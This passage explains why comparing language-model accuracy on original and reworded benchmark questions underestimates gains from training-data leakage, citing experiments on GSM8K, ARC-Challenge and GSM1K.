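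A more basic limitation is that comparing original questions with reworded ones can miss most of the gain from leakage, because the gain carries over to the rewordings. They deliberately trained four small models on 100 GSM8K questions and held out another 100. Accuracy on the leaked questions rose by 25 points relative to the held-out ones, and accuracy on rewordings the models had never seen rose by 19 points. The comparison therefore detects only the remaining 6 points and misses about 76% of the gain. The uncertainty range for that share is wide, from 50% to more than 100%, and the share may differ for larger models, since these had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

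On ARC-Challenge, comparing accuracy on the original and reworded questions failed completely for one model, because a leak raised accuracy by 49 points on the originals and 51 on the reworded versions. The reworded questions kept the same answer options, so a model that had memorised the right option could still pick it. Even when the researchers reworded the options too, the leak still raised accuracy by about 20 points.

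A gap between scores on the two wordings, after allowing for difficulty, is therefore evidence that the model benefits from the published text, though it doesn't identify the dataset the model learned from. A heavily contaminated model can show no gap, because the absence of one means only that the wording makes little difference. The same results suggest that rewording items as a defence, including the rewording and shuffling in MMLU-CF, may leave most of the advantage from a leak in place.

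Newly written problems of the same style and difficulty can reveal more than rewordings, because a model cannot reuse a memorised answer on a different problem. GSM1K, a set of such problems, could therefore expose an advantage on GSM8K that rewordings would hide. Opoku and Banahene put the largest drop on GSM1K at 8%, while Al-Lawati and colleagues cite 13%. New problems are more expensive than rewordings, though, and must closely match the old ones in difficulty.
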